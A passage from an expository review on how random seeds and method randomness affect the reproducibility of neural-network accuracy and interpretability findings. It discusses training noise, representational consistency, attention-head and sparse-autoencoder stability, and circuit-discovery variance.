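Jordan also derived a formula that predicts this chance variation in two-class problems without training many networks. Suppose a share q of networks assign an image to class 1, and a share q of such images belong to class 1. The average error rate on these images is then 2q(1 − q), and the variance of the error from network to network is half that, q(1 − q). With n test images and little true variation between networks, the variance in their scores should be about the error rate divided by 2n. For a 10% error rate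 and 1,000 images, the standard deviation would be 0.7 percentage points. The formula was very accurate across 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10. If seeds on a similar task differ by much more than the formula predicts, the networks probably differ in true accuracy.

### The objection that training noise is negligible

Jordan's result is a strong objection to the advice to retrain every time. For accuracy on CIFAR-10, the intraclass correlation is about 0.000005 after accounting for how difficult each image is across all networks, compared with 0.027 in the constructed example. With all 10,000 test images, the design effect is only about 1.05, so treating the images as independent does almost no harm.

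If a researcher trains one network by each of two such procedures, chance in training makes the difference between their true accuracies vary with a standard deviation of only √2 × 0.033 = 0.047 points. To demonstrate an improvement of half a point, the researcher therefore needs more test images, and more networks would help little. Jordan's measurement justifies assuming that other networks trained by the same procedure would have nearly the same true accuracy. He found a similar standard deviation in true accuracy, 0.034 points, for 1,000 larger networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs in many more classes.

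The objection applies even to paired bootstrapping. When errors are independent and true accuracy hardly varies, resampling the test images produces the same spread in the difference between two networks as retraining them. The bootstrap would then give about 5% false positives for claims about procedures as well as claims about networks. Bosma and colleagues found 15%, which suggests that their ensembles differed in true accuracy on the test scans. If the spread of the differences is 1.6 times the bootstrap's estimate, true differences between ensembles account for about 60% of the variance.

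The source of the test scans may explain this. All three diagnostic systems were trained on scans from some hospitals and tested on scans from others. Jordan found that true variation between seeds grows when test data differ from training data. For the ImageNet networks, the standard deviation rose from 0.034 points on the usual test photographs to 0.257 on sketches of the same kinds of objects. *Efficient and real-time polyp segmentation* reports a standard deviation in a segmentation score over five seeds of 0.005 to 0.006 on the datasets used in training and 0.014 to 0.020 on two others. These figures include some chance variation from the test images. Small training sets may also have contributed to the variation in the diagnostic systems, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

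Jordan also found an exception that didn't involve unfamiliar data. He fine-tuned two versions of the language model BERT 1,000 times each on a two-class text task. The true standard deviation in accuracy was 0.21 points for the smaller version and 2.08 for the larger one. A researcher who had measured only the smaller version would have had no reason to expect so much variation in the larger one. For the larger version, seeds that did well on one set of test items tended to do well on another, so it made sense to train several times and keep the best model.

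Training noise can determine whether a published improvement is believable. Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025), in *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, examined 347 papers from a 2023 conference. They estimated that in 86% of classification papers and 53% of segmentation papers, there was more than a 5% chance that the top-ranked method was not truly better than the runner-up. Their estimates allowed only for chance in the test scans, not for training noise. On that basis, a researcher would need at least eight times the typical 500 test images to establish a one-point gain in accuracy.

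Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, added the variance from retraining. For segmentation, their squared standard error for comparing methods A and B is

SE² + δ_A² + δ_B²

SE is the standard error from the test scans, and δ_A and δ_B are the standard deviations between seeds. More scans reduce only SE. Sanchez and colleagues set both δ values to one point, so even with unlimited scans, a one-point lead is only 0.71 standard errors and has about a 24% chance of being in the wrong direction. With Jordan's δ of 0.033 points, the same lead would be 21 standard errors.

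Sanchez and colleagues took their value from studies with small test sets, including the two medical retraining studies above, and they say it may be too high for large test sets. Jordan proved that, on average, the variance between seeds measured on a finite test set is higher than the true variance. Part of δ therefore comes from chance variation in the test scans, which SE already includes. Correcting for this may not change much, though. If we infer from the 15% that 60% of the variance is real, δ falls to about 0.8 points, and the chance that a one-point lead is in the wrong direction falls only from 24% to 18%.

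### Measuring the quantity in the claim

Jordan's small estimate is for accuracy on familiar images, and other properties of the same networks can vary much more. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, repeated the split-half test for certified robustness. A network is certifiably robust on an image if a computer can prove that no change to the image below a set size will alter the network's classification. They trained ten networks to recognise handwritten digits and tried to certify each on 100 images. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points across the networks. At one size of change, the networks were certifiably robust on an average of 54 images, with a standard deviation of 29.

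The contrast is somewhat exaggerated because Le and Cao stopped training each network when it reached 99.4% accuracy, which kept their accuracies similar. But the variation in robustness is clearly real. If all ten networks had been equally robust and their results on different images independent, the standard deviation would have been at most 5. Networks that were more robust on one half of the images were also more robust on the other half, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. Le and Cao give 0.03 as the corresponding correlation for accuracy in Jordan's study.

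On a second task, finding frost in images of Mars, the correlations were only 0.31 to 0.83. Le and Cao conclude that a network's robustness may not carry over to new images, but the data are too limited to show this. With ten networks, a correlation of 0.31 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.8, and for most sizes of change, the networks differed only slightly more than expected by chance with 100 images. The correlations could be low because these networks were about equally robust.

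Adding test data can also show how much of the variation between seeds comes from the models rather than from the choice of test recordings. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares speech recognition systems that differ only in seed, measuring how unequally each performs for speakers with different accents. Expanding the test set from 2,333 to 8,998 recordings made the bootstrap interval nine times narrower, but the standard deviation between seeds fell only from 1.27 to 1.22. It would have fallen much more if the spread had come from chance in the test recordings. However, most of the spread was variation in overall accuracy, which had a correlation of 0.94 with the measure of inequality.

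*The FID Lottery* (2026) found a similar pattern in an image generator. Across 25 training runs, a common measure of image quality had a standard deviation of 0.438, compared with 0.137 when the same network generated new images. Generating ten times as many images would reduce only the smaller figure. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that retraining a language model with new seeds changed its score about twice as much as the usual sampling error bar would suggest.

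Within one set of networks, some measures can be stable across seeds while others vary. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) puts the standard deviation of a language model's loss, the quantity that training minimises, at only about 0.008 between seeds. But for the larger language models in *Physics of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly over eight seeds, while a measure closely related to the loss stayed fairly stable. Models with similar losses may therefore still differ in their abilities.

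Two networks with equal accuracy can make different mistakes. Jordan's longest-trained CIFAR-10 networks disagreed on 5.2% of the test images. He got almost the same disagreement by changing only one starting weight, by 0.1%. Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing*, argue that the disagreement rate is incomplete because two networks can choose the same class with very different margins, so they compare the whole distribution of margins. These differences matter more than overall accuracy for the claim that feature X predicts errors, because each network makes a partly different set of errors.

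Researchers can also apply Jordan's estimator to an interpretability score, because the proof requires one number for each network and image, but that number need not be an error. With several networks trained from different seeds, they can calculate how much the networks' average scores vary and subtract the variation that would arise if each image's score varied independently. If little remains, one network may be enough for that score on that kind of image.

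## Which findings recur when a model is retrained

Jordan could compare the accuracy of thousands of networks directly because they all chose among the same ten classes. Comparing what happens inside the networks is harder because units with the same number in different networks do not correspond, so a researcher needs a measure that stays the same when the units are renumbered. In *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) used a measure that describes the activity of a whole layer in an image classifier. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) used a measure that picks out a single kind of component in a language model.

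### Ten classifiers with different starting weights

Mehrer and colleagues trained ten networks of a nine-layer design, All-CNN-C, on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They processed the same images in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. Their accuracies ranged only from 84.4% to 85.9%. The researchers also trained ten networks of a second design, All-CNN-7.

They compared the networks by means of representational dissimilarity matrices. Such a matrix records how differently a layer responds to each pair of images. Suppose a layer has three units, and a researcher shows the network two photographs of cats and one of a truck. The first step is to record the activity of each unit:

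| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat A | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat B | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Truck | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The second step is to calculate a distance between each pair of rows. Mehrer and colleagues mainly used 1 minus the correlation, which is 0 for patterns that rise and fall together and 2 for exactly opposite ones. The correlation between the two cats is 0.5, so their distance is also 0.5. The third step is to arrange the distances in a matrix:

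| | Cat A | Cat B | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat A | 0 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Cat B | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Truck | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

Renumbering the units would reorder the columns of the first table but leave every distance unchanged. The researcher can therefore compare two networks' distance matrices without knowing which units correspond.

Consistency is the squared correlation between the distances above the diagonal in one matrix and those in the other. Suppose a retrained network gives distances of 0.5 between the two cats, 1.5 between cat A and the truck, and 2 between cat B and the truck. Like the original network, it places the cats close together and the truck far away, but now cat B is farther from the truck than cat A is. The correlation between the two sets of distances is 0.79, so the consistency is 0.62.

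The real matrices each contained 499,500 distances between 1,000 test images, 100 from each class. The researchers averaged the consistency over all 45 pairs of ten networks. The networks were very similar in the first layer, but consistency fell with depth, to 44% in All-CNN-C and 71% in All-CNN-7. In ten ImageNet-trained networks of a larger design, AlexNet, consistency fell to 62% in one of the later layers but was 84% in the second-to-last. New starting weights changed the matrices about as much as training on a completely separate set of images from the same classes.

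The disagreement was mostly about individual images, as in the example with the cats. When Mehrer and colleagues compared only the average activity for each of the ten classes, consistency in the last layer of All-CNN-C was 88%, twice the figure for single images. A finding that a network represents cats as more like dogs than like trucks therefore has a good chance of recurring after retraining, much better than a finding about which cat is closest to the trucks.

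Some of the disagreement also depended on choices the researchers could change. Dropout, which switches off units at random during training, raised consistency from 44% to about 65% when each unit had a 60% chance of being off. Using dropout during testing as well, and averaging ten matrices per network, raised it to 68%. When each unit had an 80% chance of being off, however, even the class averages became less consistent. Subtracting each unit's average activity before calculating the distances helped a little. Using straight-line distance instead of correlation raised consistency without dropout from 44% to 74%, so a consistency figure means little unless the reader knows which distance measure was used.

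### Pairs of models are not independent

Mehrer and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 43% to 46% for the consistency in that last layer. As in the medical retraining study, the pairs overlap, since ten networks supply all 45 and each network appears in nine. Suppose the consistency of networks i and j is an overall average plus a deviation for each network and one for the pair. If the network deviations have variance σ_a² and the pair deviations σ_e², the average over all pairs of N networks has variance

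4σ_a²/N + 2σ_e²/(N(N − 1))

Treating the pairs as independent would instead give

2(2σ_a² + σ_e²)/(N(N − 1))

If all the variation comes from the networks, the first expression is N − 1 times the second. For ten networks, the standard error would be too small by a factor of three. Even if the published interval is too narrow by that full factor, widening it gives only about 40% to 48%, still far below the 88% for class averages. The finding therefore holds, though a smaller difference might not have.

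Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive and feedback signals differently shape the formation of language representations*, had data with the same structure, with ten seeds giving 45 pairs of matrices. The matrices came from small language models trained on an artificial language. They estimated the uncertainty by leaving out one model at a time, which removes all nine of its pairs together. This also avoids a problem with bootstrapping the models, which can draw the same model twice and compare it with itself.

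Mehrer and colleagues conclude that neuroscientists should analyse groups of networks, treating each one like a participant in an experiment. The network then becomes the unit of analysis, as the participant is in psychology. Ma and Peters (2020), in *A neural network walks into a lab*, had already proposed testing networks as psychologists test people, but they focused mainly on choosing tasks and comparing the behaviour of networks and humans.

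### Similar behaviour with different representations

Two networks can have different matrices and still behave identically. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed this in simple networks that multiply an input x by one weight matrix W₁ to get the hidden activity, and then by a second matrix W₂ to get the output. For any invertible matrix Q, one can replace W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The output stays the same because

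W₂Q⁻¹QW₁x = W₂W₁x

For example, multiplying a hidden unit's activity by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten would change no output, but that unit would then dominate the distances between images. Braun and colleagues constructed a network that solved its task perfectly while its hidden activity, plotted as points, formed the shape of an elephant. Conversely, two networks with the same W₁ and different W₂ have the same hidden activity but different outputs.

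Training may not produce every representation that could solve a task. Among the solutions with the smallest total weights, the similarities between the representations of different inputs are always the same. Braun and colleagues also show that if a network's output is robust to small random changes in its weights, the task determines its representation. Robustness to input noise does not require this. The proofs cover only linear networks, though simulations with nonlinear networks agreed.

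Whether retrained networks behave differently is therefore a separate question from whether their matrices differ. In the conference report *Large behavioral differences among deep neural networks that share the same architecture*, Fung, Ratan Murty and Rahnev (2025) compared networks' behavior on three visual tasks that 20 to 60 people had also done. For each architecture, they trained as many networks as there were people, to similar overall accuracy, and tested them on new images. The average image-by-image correlation between two networks' responses ranged from 0.20 to 0.84, depending on the task and the measure.

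A low correlation could partly reflect noise in single responses. Better evidence that the networks differ is that some were reliably more accurate than others, or consistently favoured certain answers. Jordan found almost no reliable differences in accuracy on CIFAR-10, so whether such differences appear seems to depend on the task and the measure. *Human-like individual differences emerge from random weight initializations in neural networks*, a follow-up with 60 people, found that particular networks consistently resembled particular people, and that a resemblance in one measure, such as accuracy, extended to others, such as response time.

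Language models trained with different seeds can also disagree. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, retrained the openly available Pythia language models to give ten runs at each of five sizes. Final accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, but the models' answers to multiple-choice questions agreed only moderately, scoring about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

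### Previous-token heads in 36 language models

Trott used nine of these seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of 36 models. Here a seed determines both the starting weights and how the text is shuffled into batches. Trott examined each model at 16 checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

The component of interest is an attention head. For each token (a word or part of a word), a head gives the tokens read so far weights that add up to 1. The weights determine how much information the head takes from each token. A previous-token head puts most of its weight on the token immediately before the current one. If A_h(i, j) is the weight that head h gives to token j when processing token i, its score for a sentence of n tokens is

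R_h = (1/(n − 1)) × Σ A_h(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n

The score leaves out the first token because nothing comes before it. In a four-token sentence, a head that gives weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 to the previous token scores 0.8, their average. A head that spreads its attention evenly over everything read so far would score about 0.14 in a twenty-token sentence, so a score well above that indicates a preference for the previous token.

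For each model and checkpoint, Trott took the highest score of any head. This maximum stayed low early in training and rose steeply at around 1,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens, in all four sizes. The test sentences came from ten stories, and for the smallest models Trott plotted each story separately. In those models, the rise came at about the same time for every seed and story, so the finding held across both models and texts.

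The location of the heads was less consistent. In the 14-million-parameter models, they formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across model sizes, the middle layers tended to score highest, but agreement was weak. Trott concludes that the timing of these heads is systematic but their location is not.

### How much evidence the checkpoints add

Trott fitted a single smooth curve to all the checkpoints of all the models, relating the maximum score to the logarithm of the training step. The curve accounted for 95% of the variance among the points (R² = 0.95). However, the 576 points come from only 36 training runs, with 16 checkpoints each. A model with a high score at step 100,000 will very probably have one at step 143,000, because the second checkpoint continues from the first.

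R² can still describe the 36 runs despite this dependence, since it is not a significance test. But it can be high even when runs differ in timing. In a constructed example, every run scores 0.1 at the first eleven of sixteen checkpoints and 0.9 at the last four. At the twelfth, half the runs score 0.1 and half score 0.9. A curve through the average at each checkpoint has an R² of 0.92, although it doesn't show which runs have changed by the twelfth checkpoint. Trott's data are similarly unbalanced, with eleven checkpoints at or before step 512, when the scores had hardly begun to rise.

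"Around 1,000 steps" is also imprecise because no checkpoints fall between steps 512 and 1,000. A run that developed the head at step 520 would look the same as one that developed it at step 990. The data therefore support agreement between runs only to within a factor of about two, which is still close for runs of 143,000 steps.

The R² was calculated on the same runs used to fit the curve, so it does not test the curve on new models. Holding out whole models, with all 16 checkpoints of each, would probably give nearly the same R² because the curve is so simple and the runs are so similar. The dependence between checkpoints of the same model matters more for standard errors, which could be far too small if calculated as though the 576 points were independent.

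For a claim about timing, each training run provides one observation. All nine of the smallest models developed the head at about the expected time. If they are a random sample of seeds, up to 28% of seeds could still behave differently, at the 95% confidence level. Van der Wal and colleagues found that two of the ten largest models had sudden jumps in their training loss and ended with unusually low accuracy. A researcher who picked three of those ten at random would have a 47% chance of missing both.

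Previous-token heads may appear at similar steps across the Pythia runs partly because the runs share a schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. All the runs raise it in the same way until about step 2,000. Van der Wal and colleagues found that several other measures, including accuracy, also began to change near step 1,000. Runs that differ only in seed cannot show whether the heads appear after a certain amount of text or at a certain point in the schedule.

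Trott also reduced each run to one value each for the onset, steepness and peak of the rise, which is a sound way to handle repeated checkpoints. Larger models had earlier onsets, steeper rises and higher peaks. This is good evidence about the four sizes tested, but a general claim about size rests on only four observations. Larger models also have more heads, and the highest score tends to increase with the number of heads even if individual heads are no more specialised.

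Trott also compares the whole trajectories of every pair of models. The average correlation was 0.99 for models of the same size and 0.95 for models of different sizes. The 36 models make 630 pairs, but these are not independent because each model appears in 35 of them, so the reported standard errors of 0.002 are probably too small. Mehrer and colleagues report a correlation of −0.91 (p < 0.001) between accuracy and consistency across training epochs, but the epochs are not independent either, because they all belong to the same ten runs. Any two quantities that change steadily during training will be correlated, whether or not one affects the other.

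### What counts as the same finding

Did the previous-token heads replicate? The answer is yes for timing and no for layer, with the same 36 models and the same sentences. A researcher therefore has to decide what would count as the same finding before testing it on new models. Trott distinguishes five kinds of correspondence:

| Correspondence | What recurs in another model | Result for previous-token heads |
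|---|---|---|
| Function | A component does the same job | Same attention pattern; effect on predictions untested |
| Position | It is in the same layer, or at the same relative depth | Limited agreement |
| Development | It appears at a similar point in training | Strong agreement |
| Relation | It interacts with other components in the same way | Untested |
| Configuration | It occupies a similar region or shape in the space of weights or activity | Untested |

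Trott treats function as the minimum requirement, but the experiment did not fully establish it. A head may attend to the previous token without the model using the result. Testing function would require disabling the head and checking whether the model's predictions change. Matrices like those of Mehrer and colleagues measure configuration, which was only partly similar across their classifiers even though the classifiers were almost equally accurate.

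In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out that researchers who compare models trained from different seeds implicitly treat seed-specific details as noise. They argue that a claim about a numbered neuron is usually at the wrong level of description, because earlier work found that a mechanism can persist while the neurons involved change. But they cite other cases in which the general mechanism varies between seeds, so describing a finding more abstractly does not guarantee that it will recur.

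A claim that particular attention heads recur needs an exact rule for matching heads between models. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) match each head in one model to the head with the most similar attention weights in the same layer of a retrained model. A head's stability is the similarity of its best match, averaged over all the retrained models. They trained 50 models for each design with two to eight layers and five for each twelve-layer design. In one eight-layer design, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and about 0.70 in the fifth. When they allowed matches in any layer, most heads still matched best with a head at a similar depth.

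Training with AdamW, which steadily shrinks the weights, made attention heads more stable in the deeper models with almost no effect on prediction. This fits Braun and colleagues' result that small weights restrict the possible representations, although their proof does not cover language models.

A stability score can be high even when the specific head has not recurred. Bali and colleagues found that heads in the early layers resemble one another, so a head there can easily have a good match among several near-duplicates. Short test sentences can also raise the score. The first token can attend only to itself, so all heads have the same attention pattern for that token. By this measure, a head that always attends to the current token and one that always attends to the previous token have a similarity of 1/n in a sentence of n tokens, or 0.2 for five tokens and 0.02 for fifty. This may explain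 a small part of the sharp fall in stability that Bali and colleagues found with longer prompts.

A loose matching rule can make almost any result seem to replicate. Suppose a new model has 100 heads, none of them related to its errors. On 1,000 images, each head's correlation with the errors will vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.032. If the heads are independent, the highest of the 100 correlations will average about 0.08, which would have a p-value near 0.01 if that head were the only one tested. A researcher who searches each new model for "the head that predicts errors" will therefore usually find a plausible candidate.

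To prevent this, the rule has to identify the component without using the errors that the component is supposed to predict. For example, the researcher could choose the head with the highest previous-token score on one set of texts, then test whether its activity predicts errors on another. If the rule requires a minimum score and no head in a new model reaches it, that model should stay in the results as a failure to replicate. The interpretability method also needs to be held constant, since some methods find different features when rerun on the same network.

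### Objections to looking for general findings

Trott answers several objections to this programme. One is that interpretability researchers may want to understand only one particular model. Trott accepts that generalisation does not matter in that case, as it does not for the hospital that runs a single classifier, but argues that much of the field is looking for mechanisms that recur across models. If no mechanisms recurred, researchers would have to start again with each new model.

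Automation might reduce the need to predict what an unexamined model contains, if software can find the mechanism in any model within minutes. Trott replies that researchers would still need a vocabulary for describing how the mechanisms resemble one another, and that predicting those resemblances would be a sign of progress. The matching problem is another reason for caution, because software that always returns its best candidate will return one even for a model that lacks the mechanism.

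Another fair objection is that previous-token heads are very simple and the models differ only in seed and size. Trott chose an easy case deliberately, reasoning that if findings cannot generalise here, they are unlikely to do so in harder cases. The findings did generalise, but this is weaker evidence than a failure would have been, since a more complex mechanism could vary in ways that a simple one cannot.

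Some may think that two mechanisms are the same if they have the same function, regardless of timing and position. Trott agrees that only function is strictly necessary, but also values correspondence in timing and position because differences there can be informative, especially if they can be traced to differences between the models. This seems right for research on how models develop, but a rule that finds a head in any layer is enough for someone who only wants to use that head to predict errors.

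The most practical objection is that developers rarely release several seeds or intermediate checkpoints. Trott acknowledges this and adds that downloadable models are not a representative sample of possible models, because companies and researchers built them for their own purposes. Pythia and OLMo 2, another open family of language models, allow some tests, and a study of position needs only the final weights. But researchers cannot learn from 36 Pythia models trained on the same text whether previous-token heads would appear at the same time with different data or a different learning-rate schedule.

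## Rerunning the interpretability method on one model

If a researcher finds different features in two retrained networks, the networks may differ, or the method may give a different answer each time it is run. Rerunning the method on a single unchanged network can distinguish these explanations. Papers often report the result as "stability across seeds", but that phrase has two meanings. A model seed is the random seed used to train the network being explained. An analysis seed sets the method's random choices, such as which images it samples, so changing it only repeats the measurement on the same model. Even close agreement between analysis seeds is therefore not evidence about other models.

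### Sparse autoencoders

The two kinds of seed are easy to confuse when the method itself involves training a neural network. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a model's internal activity into features. For a language model, the activity in one layer at one token is a list of numbers, h. The autoencoder turns h into a much longer list, z, in which most entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild h from z:

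z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between h and its reconstruction ĥ. The function σ keeps z sparse. In the common TopK version, it keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Each entry of z is a feature, and its column in W_dec is the direction it adds to the reconstruction. Researchers look at the texts on which a feature is active and try to describe what activates it, such as percentage signs after numbers.

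The model stays fixed during these reruns. A sparse autoencoder's training seed sets only the autoencoder's starting weights and sometimes the order of its training data, so it is an analysis seed. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks, lists instability across these seeds among the failure modes of sparse autoencoders.

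Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders with 32,768 features each on one layer of a Pythia language model. Both processed the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, and only their starting weights differed. Features have no natural order, so the researchers paired each feature in one autoencoder with exactly one in the other, choosing the pairing with the highest average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. They made one pairing from the encoder weights and another from the decoder weights. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

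Only 42% of the features were shared, and the share fell to 30% for autoencoders with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, a larger language model from Meta. Many of the unmatched features still had good explanations, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A convincing explanation is therefore weak evidence that a second autoencoder would find the same feature.

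Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders. On average, about 35% of the features in one autoencoder had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had an independent 42% chance of reappearing in each of the others, only 0.58⁸, or about 1.3%, would have gone unmatched. Some features must therefore reappear nearly every time and others almost never, so the 42% average may describe few of them.

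Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues measured this directly in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), using 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an older language model from OpenAI. For each feature, they calculated the share of the other 95 autoencoders that contained a similar decoder direction. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the others, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. The average share was about 75%. This is not directly comparable with the 42%, because the matching rule ignored the encoder and the autoencoders were half as wide.

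Individual unstable features rarely reappeared, but together they spanned much the same subspace (a region with fewer dimensions than the full space of activity) in every run, so they were not just noise. Different sets of features can span the same subspace, just as two surveyors can map the same field with differently angled axes. The main directions among one autoencoder's unstable features accounted for another's unstable features almost as well as that autoencoder's own main directions did.

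Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the pattern with artificial data built from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Features learned for the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but those learned for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that different choices of axes can cause instability, though not that they explain every unstable feature in a real language model. Researchers therefore have reason to test whether a finding about the whole subspace recurs before giving up on it.

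Stability also depends on the number of features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, retrained autoencoders of three widths on embeddings from a Gemini model, which are lists of numbers that each summarise a whole text:

| Width (number of features) | Features active per text (k) | Features matched after retraining | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 470 | 91.8% |
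| 4,096 | 32 | 3,564 | 87.0% |
| 32,768 | 64 | 17,856 | 54.5% |

The share fell, but the number of matched features rose 38-fold. Peng and colleagues argue that autoencoders recover the most common features first and that wider ones add rarer features. The table is consistent with this, but it compares only two autoencoders at each width, and k doubles in the last row. Paulo and Belrose found that raising k alone reduces the overlap, so width may not explain the whole fall.

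In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used an autoencoder with only 15 features to sort the sentences in a language model's written reasoning into categories. They trained it five times with different random seeds, and on average 93.3% of features matched between runs. They conclude that the categories come mainly from the model's activity and not from the autoencoder's seed. That seems right for this model, but all five runs used the same model, so they don't test whether the categories would appear in another.

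Training many autoencoders may not always be necessary. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that six statistics from a single autoencoder predict which of its features will reappear, with an AUROC of 0.869. A classifier fitted to one autoencoder worked almost as well on another, which tests the result on new autoencoders but not on new models.

### A circuit found forty times in the same classifier

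A circuit is the part of a model that researchers believe carries out a particular task, such as recognising crocodiles. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) looked for one circuit per class in image classifiers trained on ImageNet. They started with 50 photographs of a class and an existing method that scores the model's channels and keeps the highest-scoring ones in each layer. A channel is a group of artificial neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image.

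The choice of photographs affects the scores, so Anani and colleagues repeated the selection on 1,000 random subsets, deleting each photograph with probability 0.6. A channel entered the "certified" circuit only if there was strong evidence that the method would select it in more than 95% of such subsets. They proved that, with these settings, adding, removing or replacing any one photograph cannot change a certified decision to include or exclude a channel. This guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence.

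They then ran the whole procedure 40 times on each of 100 ImageNet classes. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of channels found in both by the number found in at least one. The average overlap was 0.973, with a 95% confidence interval of ±0.0015.

The 40 runs used the same classifier weights and started from the same photographs, so only the random deletions differed. Near the threshold, a selection frequency based on 1,000 subsets has a standard error of less than 0.01, so only channels very close to the threshold can be selected in some runs but not others. The overlap of 0.973 therefore shows that 1,000 subsets are enough to keep the variation from the procedure's own randomness small. Using more subsets would bring the overlap closer to 1 without adding any information about other classifiers.

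Forty runs give 780 pairs for each class. The confidence interval describes how much the average over 100 classes might change with a different choice of classes. Its width implies that the class averages had a standard deviation of only about 0.008, so another 100 ImageNet classes would probably give nearly the same result on this classifier. But the researchers did not retrain the classifier, so the interval would be just as narrow if every retrained classifier had a completely different circuit.

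The overlap measure would not work on a retrained classifier, because it matches channels by index number. On ImageNet, the most accurate certified circuits contained about a third of the channels. Two random sets of that size have an overlap of about 0.2, and equivalent circuits from two retrained classifiers could overlap just as little.

Anani and colleagues also tested the circuits on new images, using the same model with all channels outside the circuit switched off. On photographs chosen because they fool ordinary classifiers, accuracy was 94% for certified circuits, 60% for circuits from the original method, and 7% for the full classifier. However, they tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that made the network label every image "crocodile" would score 100%. The 94% is thus only weak evidence that the circuits capture how the classifier recognises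 each class.

### Changing the data or the settings

A method that gives stable results when only its internal randomness changes can still give different results on different data. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) looked for circuits made of connections between components in three small language models. The method they used scores each connection by replacing the signal it carries with the signal from an altered prompt and measuring how much the model's output changes. It then averages the scores over many prompts and keeps the most important connections.

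Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and found a circuit from each. The average overlap between two circuits was 0.561, ranging from 0.33 to 1.00 depending on the model and task. This is consistent with the 0.973 from the image study, where the researchers kept the same photographs and averaged over a thousand subsets before comparing circuits.

Part of the instability probably comes from the cut-off. In exact calculations, the importance of a connection typically varied between prompts by about half its average value. Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce the uncertainty in that average to about 5%. But if many connections have similar scores, even small errors will push some of them across the cut-off. Two circuits of 20 connections each that share 15 have an overlap of only 0.6. Most researchers use faster approximations, which are noisier than exact calculations.

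Puzzlingly, entirely new sets of prompts gave a higher average overlap (0.790) than the bootstrap samples did, although a bootstrap is meant to imitate drawing new data. For one model and task, the circuits' error rate was also lower with new prompts (0.15) than with bootstrap samples (0.66). The two comparisons probably differed in more than how the researchers drew the prompts. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring an overlap of at least 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples before calling a circuit stable.

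The settings can matter more than the data. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, studied how GPT-2 predicts who receives an object in sentences such as "Rachel gave a drink to". A researcher looking for the circuit behind this prediction has to choose how to score connections, what to replace their signals with, how to measure the circuit's success, and where to set the cut-off. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of options from published software, and 7,561 of those combinations produced a circuit. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a claim about its size and which layers contributed most.

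Two combinations chosen at random gave different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim, from 41% of combinations, was that the circuit is large and mainly in the early layers. The next most common, from 28%, was that it is small and mainly in the late layers.

Much of this disagreement came from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and left size out of the claim, the disagreement fell to 27.1%. Random circuits of the same sizes disagreed 38.2% of the time, so the method found some real structure, but less than a reader of a single circuit paper would probably assume.

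The random seed determined which prompts were used, and holding it fixed reduced the disagreement by only about 0.1 percentage points. A researcher who checked stability only across seeds would therefore have missed almost all of the disagreement.

Different settings can answer different questions. Méloux and colleagues note that changing the strength of a disturbance changes what the experiment tests, since the components that respond to a small disturbance may not be those that respond to a large one. In that case, the disagreement between results is not an error, but a researcher who reports "the circuit for this task" without naming the settings claims more than the analysis supports. This is another reason to keep the settings the same for every model.

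### Method noise in a test on new models

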